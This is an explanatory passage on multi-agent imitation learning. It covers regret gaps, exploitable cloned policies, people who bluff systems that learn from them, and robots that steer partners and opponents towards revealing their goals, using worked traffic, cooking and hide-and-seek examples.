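An engineer who only wants a machine to behave like a pedestrian might copy recorded behaviour and ignore rewards. Tang, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish two measures of how well such copying works. The value gap is the difference between the returns of the demonstrators and those of their imitators. The regret gap, which is much harder to close, is the difference between the two groups in how much a player could gain by deviating.

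Suppose a delivery robot learns to cross the road from recordings in which drivers always slow down and pedestrians always go first. Drivers slow down because half of the pedestrians would fail to stop in time if a car kept going. A driver who kept going would gain 2 if the pedestrian stopped and lose 4 otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, compared with 0 for yielding. The recordings never show a car that keeps going, but the robot happens to stop whenever it meets one.

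As long as drivers slow down, the robot behaves exactly as a pedestrian would, so the value gap is zero. But a driver who keeps their speed will earn 2 instead of 0. Once drivers discover this, the robot will never get to go first. Its returns in ordinary traffic do not show this weakness, because they do not depend on how it reacts to a driver who keeps going.

Better coverage of such situations would help. As Freihaut and Ramponi note, Tang and colleagues showed that a learner can recover an equilibrium if the demonstrations cover enough of the game, and players in a QRE provide this coverage automatically because they take every action at least occasionally. But coverage may be thin when data is limited. If one driver in 1,000 keeps going, 5,000 recordings will contain only about five examples of how pedestrians react.

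Policies that copy demonstrators are not always easy to exploit. In a version of keep-away, where an adversary tries to keep an agent from reaching a target, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues estimated how much either player could gain by deviating. The estimated gain was 0.011 for the demonstrators' policies and 0.032 for policies learned by behaviour cloning, compared with 41.3 for random ones. Both players started each round at random positions, which probably gave the demonstrations unusually good coverage of the game's states.

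Bergerault and colleagues report that later work fills the gaps by deliberately exploring the situations that deviations would lead to. This requires controlling all the players in turn. They object that such control is unrealistic when some players are adversaries, but a driving simulator could provide some of it. Researchers could program a simulated car to keep going and record how people react.

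Low regret is also a limited guarantee, because regret measures what one player could gain while everyone else's policy stays fixed. If the delivery company reprogrammed its robots to be more assertive, drivers would change their behaviour too, and regret does not measure the effect of that change. Bergerault and colleagues chose to study leaders and followers partly for this reason.

With a learned reward, the robot could work out how to respond to a car that keeps going, rather than react arbitrarily. But if no driver in the recordings kept going, the recordings may not show what pedestrians want in that situation either.

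### When people gain by misleading the observer

The active method also assumes that followers consider only the current policy when choosing how to respond. Followers who know that another party is learning from their choices may have a reason to choose differently.

Suppose the taxi company studies one regular pedestrian at the driveway and uses the results to set its cars' permanent policy. During the test, its cars go 90% of the time. An ordinary pedestrian who behaves naturally will earn about zero per encounter, but the company will learn that its cars should always go. After that, the pedestrian will earn about −0.07 per encounter.

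The pedestrian could instead pretend to be contrary by going 97% of the time during the test. The pedestrian would average −3.3 per encounter while bluffing, but would persuade the company that its cars should always yield, and would then earn 1.73 per encounter. If the bluff lasted ten test encounters, the later earnings would make up for it after 19 more.

If the company kept recording, it might notice the deception. It would expect the pedestrian to go 27% of the time when its cars always yield, while an ordinary pedestrian would go 73%. But the pedestrian could keep deceiving the company by going only 27% of the time, and would still earn 1.27 per encounter.

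Nobody would knowingly step in front of real cars to influence a taxi company's software, but some bluffs are much less dangerous, such as pretending not to have noticed a car. The incentive to bluff also depends on how much one person's behaviour affects the model. A pedestrian who is one of thousands in a dataset has almost no influence, and so has little reason to bluff.

Deception is more likely when the same few people meet the same observer repeatedly. Poachers who suspected that rangers were learning from their movements could avoid their favourite site until the patrols moved elsewhere. Bergerault and colleagues' simulated poachers cannot do this, because they respond only to the current patrol policy. An analyst could include bluffing in the model of how people choose, but each action would then be weaker evidence of what the person wants.

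### Robots that steer people towards revealing choices

A robot can also create informative situations during a single encounter. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for critical decision points, which are states where people with different goals would act differently. In the driveway example, a driver who goes 90% of the time creates a very clear critical decision point, while one who goes 20% of the time creates none, because ordinary and contrary pedestrians then behave identically.

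The robot starts with a list of goals the person might have and a set of policies for each goal. It looks several moves ahead and measures how much the policies for different goals differ at each state it could reach. It chooses a move that makes progress on the task and leads towards states where those policies differ. After each human action, it updates the probability of every goal with Bayes' rule.

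In one test, the robot and its partner took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the partner knew which one. Many recipes begin with the same steps, so the robot did those general jobs, such as fetching water. This left the partner with actions specific to the meal.

A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The table shows the number of extra steps with each method, first in simulation and then in single trials with a physical robot.

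| Method | Simulation, average | Smoothie, real robot | Parfait, real robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steering towards decision points | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximising information about the goal | 7.0 | 7 | 8 |
| Decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Acting on the most likely goal | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot that tried only to maximise information often took very specific actions, such as fetching an onion when the partner was making a smoothie. The robot that acted on the most likely goal made early mistakes when several meals were still plausible, and these mistakes made the partner's goal harder to infer.

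The simulated partner always followed one of the recipes the robot knew, so the robot's model of its partner was essentially correct. In the trials with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the partner. The results are good evidence that the planning works when the model fits the partner. Ghose and colleagues assume that people do not make mistakes or change their minds, and the results do not show how well the planning would work with people who do.

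In a hide-and-seek game, the robot played the seeker against an opponent with a reason to conceal their plans. The hider followed a secret route to a hiding place, but left the route and fled whenever the seeker came into view. A seeker that only tried to stay close kept triggering these escapes, and its estimates of the hider's route became inaccurate. Ghose and colleagues' seeker showed itself briefly to drive the hider towards a decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went.

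Their seeker caught the hider faster than two alternative seekers did in all four simulated environments. With physical robots, it took 27 steps on average, compared with about 51 for a seeker that tried to stay close and 66 for one that explored at random. A researcher steered the hider along one of six routes from the seeker's list.

A hider who understood the method could defeat it with a false turn. Suppose hiders heading for the kitchen turn left at a junction 95% of the time, and those heading for the garage turn left 5% of the time. If the seeker initially thinks both destinations are equally likely, a single left turn raises its estimate for the kitchen to 95%. A hider who wanted to reach the garage could turn left, wait for the seeker to commit to the kitchen, and double back. The simulated hiders never tried this, because their only response to the seeker was a fixed escape manoeuvre.
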